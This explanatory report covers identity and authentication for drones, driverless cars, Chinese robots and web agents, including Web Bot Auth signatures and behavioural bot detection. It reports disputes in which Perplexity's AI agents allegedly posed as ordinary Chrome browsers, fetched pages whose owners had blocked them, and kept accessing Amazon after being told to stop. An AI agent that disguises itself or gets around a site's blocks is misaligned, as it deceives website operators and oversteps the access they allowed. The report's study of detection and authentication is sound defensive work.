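Veara and colleagues' proposal, TBRD, fills that frame using a method called TESLA, which publishes keys retroactively, as in the ADS-B proposal. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have offered a service of this kind since July 2025.

Before the flight, the pilot's phone picks a random secret, *K*<sub>4</sub>, and runs it repeatedly through a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse:

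*K*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>4</sub>), *K*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>3</sub>), *K*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>2</sub>), *K*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>1</sub>)

Someone who learns *K*<sub>1</sub> can work out *K*<sub>0</sub> but not *K*<sub>2</sub>. The phone keeps *K*<sub>4</sub>, loads the next three keys into the drone and sends *K*<sub>0</sub> to a trusted online service, together with the identities of the drone and its operator and the planned length of the flight. The drone then sends one message a second:

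| Time | Reported position | Key that makes the code | Key revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | Car park | *K*<sub>1</sub> | None |
| 12:00:02 | Road | *K*<sub>2</sub> | *K*<sub>1</sub> |
| 12:00:03 | Stadium | *K*<sub>3</sub> | *K*<sub>2</sub> |

The officer's phone stores the car park message because it cannot check it yet. A second later it receives *K*<sub>1</sub>, recomputes the message's code and finds that it matches. It also hashes *K*<sub>1</sub> once and compares the result with the *K*<sub>0</sub> that the service holds for this drone. If the two are the same, the car park message is genuine. The third message reveals *K*<sub>2</sub>, which the phone uses to confirm the road message in the same way, except that it must hash *K*<sub>2</sub> twice to get *K*<sub>0</sub>. The phone cannot check the stadium message until it receives *K*<sub>3</sub>.

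By 12:00:02 everyone in range knows *K*<sub>1</sub>, but receivers no longer accept new messages that use it. This works only if the drone's and receiver's clocks roughly agree, which satellite time makes possible. If the officer's phone misses the second message, it can still take *K*<sub>2</sub> from the third, hash it to get *K*<sub>1</sub>, and check the first.

Veara and colleagues measured the computing resources that TBRD's code and a digital signature require by running each on a small processor of a type common in Remote ID modules. Each calculation covered 100 bytes of data.

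| | TBRD | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 10 milliseconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Authentication data | 68 bytes | At least 139 bytes |
| Average power | 129 milliwatts | 216 milliwatts |

The processor could not produce signatures fast enough to send one every second, as the standard requires. But the comparison favours TBRD because Veara and colleagues chose a signature with a 512-bit key to match the theoretical strength of TBRD's code. The more common 64-byte signatures take up about as much room as TBRD's data and are quicker to compute than the one in the test.

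In a simulation, four drones flew between opposite corners of a 40-metre square and used one another's Remote ID messages to avoid collisions. Without authentication, five fake drones made all four real ones change course, though nothing collided. With TBRD, the real drones ignored ten fakes and kept to their paths. The simulation sent messages over a computer network instead of by radio, so it tested the logic of the checks but not how well they work under radio interference.

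The fakes in the simulation had valid chains of keys, but they failed because nobody had registered those keys with the online service. TBRD's protection depends on the service's operator being honest and careful about whom it enrols, much as trust in a certificate depends on its issuer. It also depends on the phone, since a thief who extracts the starting secret can make every key for that flight. Someone who captures the drone gets only the unused keys for its current flight. If a flight outlasts its supply of keys, the drone goes back to sending unauthenticated messages.

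An officer writing a report can safely wait a second for the key, but a drone that has to avoid a collision may need to act sooner.

### Identifiers tied to keys

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) takes a different approach in its Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP), which uses digital signatures. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol's aims, which include using existing internet resources.

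DRIP replaces the serial number with a 128-bit identifier, the DRIP Entity Tag. Part of the tag identifies the registry where the drone is enrolled, and half of it is a hash of the drone's public key. An impostor that copies the tag but has a different key pair can be detected, because the hash of its public key won't match the one in the tag. Even if it also copies the drone's public key, it can't sign new messages without the private key.

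The officer's phone checks that the drone's public key matches the tag, that a signed statement from the registry confirms the drone is enrolled there, and that the drone's signature matches its recent messages. The phone needs the registry's public key in advance, but it doesn't need an internet connection at the stadium. IETF's *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, the standard published in June 2024, describes this as real-time assessment even for observers without internet access. To save room, a drone can sign a list of hashes of several recent messages instead of signing each message separately.

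With TBRD, by contrast, the officer must query the online service about the flight, either at the time or later. DRIP puts more work on the drone and relies on a private key that lasts longer than one flight. A thief who extracts the key from a captured drone can impersonate that drone until the registry revokes the key and observers learn of the revocation. For a police officer who must decide on the spot, DRIP's offline check outweighs these drawbacks. As with ADS-B, neither method will help much in the United States while the FAA accepts unsigned messages.

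A drone misled by counterfeit satellite signals would sign the wrong position, as the aircraft near Smolensk would have, and an owner could tamper with a drone's software. Ward, Isaacson and colleagues (2026) proposed checking the radio signal itself in *Detecting Falsified UAV Telemetry*, a talk scheduled for a radio conference in September. The signal from a drone 50 metres away should normally be stronger than the signal from one a kilometre away. Their preliminary simulations indicate that comparing signal strength with the claimed position can expose a false claim. They planned to add the signal's direction and its Doppler shift, the change in frequency that movement causes. One receiver could make these comparisons, whereas multilateration needs several. However, signal strength is only a rough guide to distance because buildings weaken signals and beacons vary in power, so the simulations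 are little evidence yet of how well the method would work in a city.

### Who should see where the pilot is?

American pilots objected strongly to broadcasting their position publicly. Many feared that people angry about drones would confront, assault or rob them, and several worried about young pilots and women in particular. In a survey by the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, 90% of drone owners were uncomfortable with publicly sharing information such as their location and flight history. Some commenters recalled the 1989 murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, which led Congress to restrict access to drivers' records.

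The FAA replied that the broadcast is anonymous because only officials can connect a serial number with a name. This addresses the comparison with drivers' records but not the fear of assault, because an angry neighbour can use a phone to see where the pilot is without knowing the pilot's name.

The FAA also cited the session ID, a temporary identifier that a drone with built-in equipment could send instead of its serial number. Session IDs would make it harder for a competitor to track a delivery company's drones from day to day, much as rotating certificates make cars harder to track. They were still a future option when GAO reported in 2024, and they would not hide the pilot's position.

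The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, focused on the privacy of people on the ground. It had urged the FAA to give the public real-time access to drone IDs, according to its *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021). A woman who finds a drone hovering at her bedroom window has a strong claim to know which drone it is, and the FAA wants people like her to be able to report it.

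A bystander can report a drone to the police using its identifier and position, and it is the police who need to find the pilot. Several commenters proposed limiting what the public can see. Qualcomm suggested showing the public only some of the data, and Pierce Aerospace, which makes Remote ID equipment, wanted encryption or similar protection so that only police could read the message. With encryption, thousands of police agencies would need keys, and a single leak could expose every pilot. Even so, the argument for public identification supports publishing a drone's identifier much more strongly than it supports publishing the pilot's position. Japan's minimum requirements do not include the pilot's position.

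The FAA kept the entire broadcast public. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the rule permits unconstitutional searches, reasoning that pilots generally cannot expect privacy in the location of a drone system during flight. The court did not decide whether the broadcast is good policy.

### Drones that broadcast nothing

Many commenters told the FAA that criminals would not comply with Remote ID. The FAA conceded that some would not, but argued that "a noncompliant actor will stand out" and that police could then concentrate on that actor. Department of Justice officials similarly told GAO they hoped Remote ID would help them distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might be used for crime.

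If a drone isn't broadcasting Remote ID, the officer at the stadium will know it's there only if she notices it in another way, such as by seeing or hearing it. Even then, there are several innocent reasons why it might not appear on her phone. It may be a 240-gram drone flown for fun, its transmitter may have failed, or her phone may be out of range. The FAA can also authorise flights without Remote ID for research.

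Mistakes about drones that don't broadcast Remote ID matter more now that more police can act against drones. The status page for GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) records that in December 2025 Congress authorised state and local police to act against drones that pose a credible threat to people, large public gatherings or critical infrastructure. Before that, only a few federal departments had express authority to use counter-drone technology. Remote ID can help officers rule out drones that are following the rules, as long as the messages are genuine. Radar, cameras and microphones can detect a drone that broadcasts nothing, but they can't identify its owner or show whether it has permission to be there.

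## How do vehicles and robots on the street prove who they are?

A driverless taxi has a licence plate like any other car, and in California the company behind it also needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver on board, and six have received permits to test without one.

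### What an officer can check in California

If a police officer in San Francisco sees a car with nobody at the wheel make an illegal turn, she can look up its plate and consult the plan that every driverless car company must give to emergency services. The plan includes pictures of the company's vehicles or other means to identify them. It also explains how to tell whether a car is driving itself and where to find its registration, permit and proof of insurance.

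The plan also gives a telephone number for emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, staff who can follow the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The call is a useful second check because a plate can be stolen or copied, and the company should know where its cars are. But the line has to work when many people need it. During a blackout in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the state, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes.

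The officer cannot give a ticket to a driver who doesn't exist. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what she can do instead:

1. She may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. She fills in a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. It records the plate number, the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.
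3. She leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers in the car, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If she hasn't stopped the car, she sends it to the company's address.
4. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if she has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

The DMV therefore learns of a violation from the company accused of it. The California State Assembly paper notes that police need not send the DMV a copy of the notice, and that it is unclear how they could find out whether the notice arrived. Relying on the company is risky. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the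 dragging. If police sent the DMV a copy of each notice, the DMV would not have to rely on the company.

The notice also has no set penalty. Arizona, where Waymo has run driverless cars for longer, has a simpler rule. A 2018 executive order lets police issue an ordinary traffic citation to the company that tests or operates the car. California relies more on its power over permits. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also restrict where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it runs. On 17 November it banned Waymo from state freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the ban to cars that drove through construction zones. Another new rule penalises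 companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

None of these measures depends on knowing who was supervising the car. The permit makes the company answerable regardless of who that person is or where they are. They may be outside the United States, since the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff.

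Companies that run driverless cars sometimes have to check who is giving them orders. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. A company must confirm within that time that the order came from a real official.

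Delivery robots on pavements usually have no state licence plate. Virginia, which in 2017 became the first American state to legislate for them, requires a visible marker with the owner's name and contact details and a number identifying the individual robot. A bystander can read the marker and call the owner, but the marker, like a plate, doesn't prove that it belongs on that robot.

### How cars sign their messages

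Some cars also identify themselves to each other by radio. In the American design, a car broadcasts its position, speed, direction and braking about ten times a second, so that a driver behind a lorry can get a warning about a stopped car she can't see. The receiving car has no time to find out who sent the warning and needs to verify only that it came from tested and approved equipment.

The IEEE 1609.2 standard defines how to sign these messages and the format of the certificates. Each certificate also states which messages its holder may send. For example, an ambulance's certificate can allow it to request a green light, while an ordinary car's cannot. The standard therefore covers authorization as well as authentication, unlike Remote ID for drones.

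If a car used one certificate for years, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Benedikt Brecht and colleagues describe the American answer in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018). ("V2X" means vehicle-to-everything.) A research consortium of carmakers developed the system with the US Department of Transportation. It works as follows:

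1. **Enrolment.** An approved device receives a long-lived enrolment certificate. The car uses it only to ask for other certificates and never broadcasts it.
2. **Supply.** The car sends one request to a registration authority, which checks the enrolment certificate. The authority expands the request into thousands of separate ones, shuffles them with other cars' requests and passes them to a second body, the pseudonym certificate authority. That body signs the certificates and encrypts them so that only the car can read them.
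3. **Rotation.** At least 20 certificates, and at most 40, are valid in any week. The car switches to another about every five minutes and changes its radio address at the same time.
4. **Reports.** If a car receives a signed message that makes no sense, such as a position in the middle of a building, it can send the message to a misbehaviour authority. A proxy removes information about where the report came from.
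5. **Revocation.** If the misbehaviour authority concludes that a car is faulty or hostile, it puts the car on a list that other cars download, and the registration authority gives it no more certificates.

A car can load up to three years of certificates at once, or 3,120 at 20 a week. If it uses each certificate for five minutes, a week's 20 certificates last 100 minutes, so a car that drives longer than that in a week has to reuse some. Issuing more each week would improve privacy, but a dishonest car can already use 20 valid certificates to pose as 20 cars, and a larger supply would let it pose as more.

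Rotating certificates works best against an observer with a few scattered receivers. Björn Wiedersheim and colleagues showed in simulations in 2010 that an eavesdropper who picks up nearly every message can follow cars through the changes, because each new certificate appears just where the old one was last used.

### Excluding a car without naming it

The American design divides the work so that no single body can connect a car's certificates:

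| Body | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which enrolled car asked for certificates | What the certificates contain |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which car it is for |
| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the secret that connects a car's certificates | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | The certificates that appear in reports | Which car they belong to, unless the others help |

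Revocation would be very hard if nobody could tell which 3,120 certificates belong to a car, because the misbehaviour authority would have to discover and list them one at a time. The two linkage authorities solve this problem with a one-way hash function *H*, as TBRD does for drones.

For each car, one linkage authority picks a secret seed *a*<sub>1</sub> and the other picks *b*<sub>1</sub>. Every week each authority hashes its seed to get the next one, so *a*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*a*<sub>1</sub>), *a*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(*a*<sub>2</sub>) and so on. The car's certificate number *j* for week *w* contains the value

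*v* = *F*(*a*<sub>*w*</sub>, *j*) ⊕ *F*(*b*<sub>*w*</sub>, *j*),

where *F* is an encryption function that turns a seed and a number into digits that look random, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. To anyone without both seeds, the car's 20 values for the week look unrelated.

Now suppose the misbehaviour authority decides in week 30 to exclude the car. The other bodies help it to trace a reported certificate to the right pair of seeds, and it publishes *a*<sub>30</sub> and *b*<sub>30</sub>. Every other car can compute the 20 values for that week, hash the seeds to get those for week 31, and continue to week 156. Two short numbers cancel all 2,540 of the remaining certificates. Nobody can work backwards to *a*<sub>29</sub>, so the car's earlier journeys stay private. (TBRD reveals its chain in the opposite direction, because there each new key has to be unpredictable.)

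The excluded car loses its privacy from then on, since anyone with the list can recognise its certificates if it keeps broadcasting. Other cars' privacy depends on the bodies staying separate. A company that ran all of them could track any car, and so could the bodies themselves if they pooled their records.

Revocation doesn't require the owner's name, only a way to exclude the equipment. An officer investigating a crash would still need the plate.

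Europe uses a simpler system. An enrolment authority knows the car's identity, and an authorisation authority issues its short-lived certificates without learning which car they are for. The limits below come from Brecht and colleagues and the European Commission's *Certificate Policy for Deployment and Operation of European Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems* (2018).

| | American design | European policy |
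|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid at once | 20 to 40 | Up to 100 |
| Lifetime of each | One week | Up to one week |
| Supply loaded in advance | Up to three years | Up to three months |
| How a car is excluded | Published list, and no new certificates | No new certificates |

Under the European policy, a misbehaving car can keep sending valid messages until its supply of certificates runs out, which may take three months. The advantage is that cars don't need to download a list of revoked cars, and nobody publishes data that make an excluded car easy to track.

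### Does it work on real roads?

Europe has more cars that sign their messages than the United States. Volkswagen has built the equipment into the Golf since 2019 and into several later models, and more than a million such cars are on the road. In 2019, EU governments blocked a regulation that would have given the certificate policy legal force, so carmakers take part by choice. In January 2017, the US road safety regulator proposed requiring new cars to have radios for these messages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. American experience comes largely from pilot projects, such as one in New York City with about 3,000 vehicles.

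These deployments show that cars can sign and check messages in traffic. The evidence that anyone can reliably detect a misbehaving car is much weaker and comes almost entirely from simulations. In 2018 Rens van der Heijden, Thomas Lukaseder and Frank Kargl published VeReMi, a dataset of simulated traffic in which some cars report false positions in five different ways. They tested four simple plausibility checks on it, and none did well against all five.

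False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed attacks. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and send ten messages a second, they send 36 billion messages a day. A check that wrongly flags one message in a million would produce 36,000 false reports daily, even if only one other car received each message. The misbehaviour authority therefore has to combine many reports before it excludes a car, and a car that sends false messages only briefly may never trigger enough of them. In 2023 ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a common format for misbehaviour reports, which should make them easier to combine, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to exclude a car.

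### Identity numbers for robots in China

China has gone furthest in numbering robots. In May 2026 a standards committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that two digits identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and 17 the individual robot. The platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots by early June.

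It is less clear that the codes were compulsory. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". But Guangming Daily reports that mandatory standards were still being prepared, and that the only standards at that point were group standards, which industry bodies issue and companies may choose to follow. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) also describes robot "ID cards" as still to come.

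In November the ministry published draft rules that would cover every kind of robot, including industrial and service robots. It took comments until 5 December, according to the Chinese technology news report *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (IT之家, 2026). The underlying national standard is voluntary but, according to the report, becomes binding in practice once government rules refer to it.

According to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), manufacturers would have to put the code on each robot before it leaves the factory, in digital storage and in forms that people and machines can read. They would then have 20 working days to file it with the platform. A manufacturer could normally request codes each year for up to three times its previous year's output, and the platform would cancel any codes still unfiled at the end of the following January. These limits should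 make it harder to stockpile spare identities.

If a robot has a code, anyone can scan it with a phone to see the robot's manufacturer, model and production date. This lookup identifies the robot but doesn't authenticate it. It can expose an invented number, but a copy of a real robot's code would bring up the real robot's details. The draft requires the code to be durable, unalterable and hard to replace, which protects the label on the genuine robot. The requirements reported so far do not include a signature or any other way for the robot to prove that the code is its own.

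Stronger checks may follow. Guangming Daily mentions plans for standards on identity recognition. In June a robotics centre in Shanghai announced a "black box U-shield" to go with the code, according to a brief report in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报, *"一机一码"赋予每台机器人专属身份证*. Chinese banks use "U-shield" for the small devices that hold customers' signing keys, so the centre may have something similar in mind, but the announcement did not explain how its U-shield works.

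Repairs complicate this further because a robot can keep its number while its parts change. To address this, the standard released with the platform in May requires an authorised repairer who replaces a key part to link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests, according to 周 (2026) in a report for Xinhua's Chinese service, *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*.

The code also identifies the manufacturer, who may have sold the robot long ago. In March, police in Macau took away a humanoid robot that had reportedly startled passers-by. They could have learned who built it by scanning a code, but they would also have needed to know who was running it and whether that person had permission to have it on the street.

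## How can a website tell which company sent an agent?

A website receives only requests for its pages, and most of them contain no proof of who sent them. Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy her running shoes, and the agent requests a page from an online shop. The shop may want to know which company runs the agent so that it can limit how many pages the agent fetches, block it, or complain to the company if an order goes wrong.

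### Names, addresses and robots.txt

A request normally includes a user-agent name, a line of text that describes the software. For example, the crawler (page-collecting program) that OpenAI uses to gather training data has the name GPTBot. But anyone can put that name on their own requests, which is called user-agent spoofing. Software may also give a misleading name for harmless reasons. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent controlling a Chromium browser may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

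*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) examined the names that visitors give when they collect web pages for AI chatbots. The researchers placed unique strings on their own websites, then matched strings in the chatbots' answers to the visits that had collected them. Gemini's material came through Googlebot and Copilot's through Bingbot, as Google and Microsoft declare. Claude's came through a crawler run by the search company Brave, so a site that blocked only Anthropic's crawlers could still have supplied Claude. The visitors that supplied a chatbot called Solar used the names of ordinary browsers (Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge).

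Some operators publish the network addresses that their agents use, so a website can check whether a request from "GPTBot" came from one of them. An address is harder to fake than a name. But many operators rent their machines from cloud companies, which own the addresses, and Meunier and Major point out that little ties a published list of addresses to the company renting them. Dedicated addresses are expensive. Some agents also use many networks. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent agents to their own test sites. The cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern arrived from 35 and 34 different networks, respectively, while ChatGPT's agent always arrived from the same one.

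Comparing the bot name given in each request with the network it came from gives a rough idea of how common spoofing is. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) looked at well-known bots that sent over 90% of their requests from one network, and treated the few requests from elsewhere as possible fakes. It found 18 bots with such requests. For example, most GPTBot requests came from Microsoft's network, but some came from a Turkish telecoms company. This method can misclassify real requests as fake. ClaudeBot requests came mainly from Amazon's network and occasionally from Google's cloud, but Anthropic rents computers from both companies, so the requests from Google's cloud may have been real. The count may also have missed some fakes, because the researchers' institution was probably filtering them out first.

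The third traditional tool, robots.txt, is a file in which a website's owner asks bots, by name, to stay away from some or all of the site's pages. It does not identify anyone, and it works only if a bot reads the file, finds its own name and follows the request. According to the same study, AI assistants and AI search crawlers check the file less often than other kinds of bot.

### How Web Bot Auth works

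Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures to identify agents. An IETF working group is developing it, and the current draft, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, dates from 1 September 2026. Cloudflare provides security and hosting services to websites. If Ana's agent used the system, its visit to the shop would go like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own website.
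2. The agent's software adds three lines to its request. They contain the address of the key file, a list of what the software has signed, and the signature. The list also gives a fingerprint of the key and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The signature has to cover the shop's domain name and the address of the key file. It can also cover the particular page. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours.
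4. The shop fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from the operator's website. It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The shop finds the key that matches the fingerprint, checks the signature and makes sure it has not expired.

The shop can do all this itself or leave it to a company that handles its traffic, such as Cloudflare. Whoever does it must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could sign with its own key, give an honest operator's address and pass the check.

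Sometimes the shop can't fetch the key file, perhaps because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as unverified rather than invalid. Otherwise, a fault at one operator could make all its agents look like impostors.

The minimum signature gives limited protection against replay. If it covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who captures it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. If the agent also signs the page's address, a captured signature works only for that page. The shop can also ask for a nonce, a one-time value that lets it detect reuse. The signature does not cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a fingerprint of them. The minimum may be enough for reading public pages, but a shop taking Ana's order should ask for more.

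The draft also has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose private key has been stolen can only remove the matching public key from the file and wait for websites to fetch the new version. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day. Suppose the shop fetches the file at 11:00, a thief copies the private key at noon and the operator removes the public key at 13:00. The shop could go on accepting the thief's signatures until 11:00 the next morning.

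### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed those parts of the request. If the address belongs to OpenAI's website, the shop has good reason to think that OpenAI sent the agent. A signature linked to an unknown website only lets the shop recognise the same sender next time. Fraudsters can publish keys too, and move to a new address when the old one gets a bad reputation.

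Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature doesn't reveal who runs an agent, and that it doesn't prove the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it asks. A well-known company could sign every request while its agent copied the shop's entire catalogue. The signature also does not show that Ana agreed to the purchase, so separate proof of her permission is needed.

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a file in which operators would describe their agents. It would list contact details, the agent's purpose, its name for robots.txt and how many requests to expect. One entry distinguishes a "fetcher", which acts when a user asks, from a "crawler", which explores on its own. As with A2A's Agent Cards, the operator writes the description itself, but the shop would know whom to hold responsible for its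 accuracy. Anyone could compile a register of such files.

Many agents use browsers that another company runs in the cloud. The agent's operator and the browser company can each sign the agent's request, which lets the website tell the two companies apart. However, the signatures do not prove that the operator authorized the browser company to act for it.

### Behind schedule but already in use

The working group began in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to send its main specifications for approval by April 2026 and a guide for operators by August. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September and had not yet sent it for approval.

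Disagreement about the purpose of the work helps explain the delay. According to the minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), three participants objected to the documents and wanted to define the problem and the use cases first. One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested that certificates exchanged when a connection opens would use fewer resources. According to a summary in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group had no clear view of its scope.

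Companies are already signing agents' requests, although the standard is not final. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Amazon offers signing to customers whose agents use its cloud browser. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's web firewall can check signatures for the websites they protect. These deployments show that the method works on the live web, but not how many agents use it. Meunier and Major note that most web requests have no signature and warn websites against drawing conclusions about a sender from a missing signature.

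### Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported three to six million requests a day from an undeclared crawler that looked like Chrome on a Mac, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of user-agent spoofing.

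Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. It said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler and should not be subject to rules for crawlers.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had tried to block it. The evidence for how many requests Perplexity sent is weaker, because Cloudflare had to identify the sender of unsigned traffic. If Browserbase and Perplexity had both signed their requests, Cloudflare could have counted them separately. Signatures would not have settled whether robots.txt applies to an assistant acting on a user's request.

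Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that Perplexity broke federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and continuing to send it after being told to stop. Perplexity answered that the assistant acts for the customer with permission and should have the same access as the customer. It also said that customers' login details stay on their own devices, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income.

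In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep its assistant out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to win because a customer's permission does not count as Amazon's. By that reasoning, an agent needs permission from both its user and the website. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, take a position closer to Perplexity's, arguing that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access and that websites should limit its rate of requests instead of blocking it. But they also want agents to declare who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do. Inherited access is therefore a poor defence for an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser, because Amazon can't apply a separate limit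 to agents it can't distinguish from customers.

### Agents in the user's own browser

Comet is hard to distinguish from a human customer because it runs on the customer's computer. If Ana's agent works inside her own browser, its requests come from her home network and use her logged-in session, so the shop receives the same IP address, cookies and browser name as when she shops herself.

Fayolle and colleagues tested several agents of this kind, including Claude for Chrome, an extension that operates the user's browser. Local agents had the user's own network address, with its good reputation. When Claude for Chrome opened an encrypted connection, it offered a pattern of technical options that ordinary Chrome also produced. The researchers could still identify the agents, but only by combining these signals with details of the browser itself.

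Such an agent could sign its requests, but the operator would have to decide where to keep the key. If every copy of the extension contained the same private key, one dishonest user could extract it and sign as the operator. If each user had a separate key, websites could use it to track them, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people. The operator could instead keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, but then the browser would have to contact that server before sending a request.

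### Can behaviour give an agent away?

When an agent doesn't sign its requests, a website can look for differences in how software and people browse. Kang and colleagues built a site with five small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. They recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection, and every click, scroll and mouse movement. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish six agents, human visitors and three traditional crawlers, and it identified all of them correctly. When given only the first three requests, it scored just above 60% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

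Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six of their agents from people and from one another after only one visit, without using mouse movements. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

These are good results, but a busy website is a harder test. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from two of their own laptops, while real customers use old phones, company networks and screen readers. An agent's behaviour can also change whenever its operator updates it.

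Even an accurate test produces many false alarms if impostors are rare. Suppose 1 visitor in 1,000 is an impostor, and a test catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 visitors, 100 are impostors and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people and honest agents. The share of flagged visitors who are impostors is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

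The result depends heavily on how common impostors are and how often the test is wrong about other visitors:

| Impostors among visitors | Others wrongly flagged | Impostors among flagged visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

In the first case, a shop that blocked every flagged visitor would turn away 11 genuine visitors for each impostor. It would do better to ask flagged visitors for another check, such as confirming the order on a phone.

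Researchers would need about 3,000 independent human visits without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that a test's false alarm rate is 0.1% or lower. Fayolle and colleagues' dataset has only 1,383 visits, including those by bots.

Behavioural tests are better at detecting automation than at detecting impostors, partly because automation is so common. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a Cloudflare figure that more than half of web traffic is automated. If half of a shop's visitors were software, and a test for software had the same error rates, 99% of the visitors it flagged would be software. But the shop still wouldn't know who sent them. BrowserUse is partly open source, so recognising it doesn't reveal which company or person is running it, or whether Ana asked it to buy shoes.

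### What email suggests about adoption

Email had a similar problem because anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line, so the industry now uses three measures together. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail, much like a published list of an agent's addresses. DKIM, which the IETF standardised in 2007, adds a signature that receivers check with a key published under the sender's domain. DMARC lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that uses its domain but passes neither check.

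Web Bot Auth resembles DKIM but has no equivalent of DMARC. An operator can sign its agents' requests, but the draft doesn't define a way for it to announce that it signs all of them. If a website gets an unsigned request that claims to be from GPTBot, the website can't determine from the draft whether to reject it.

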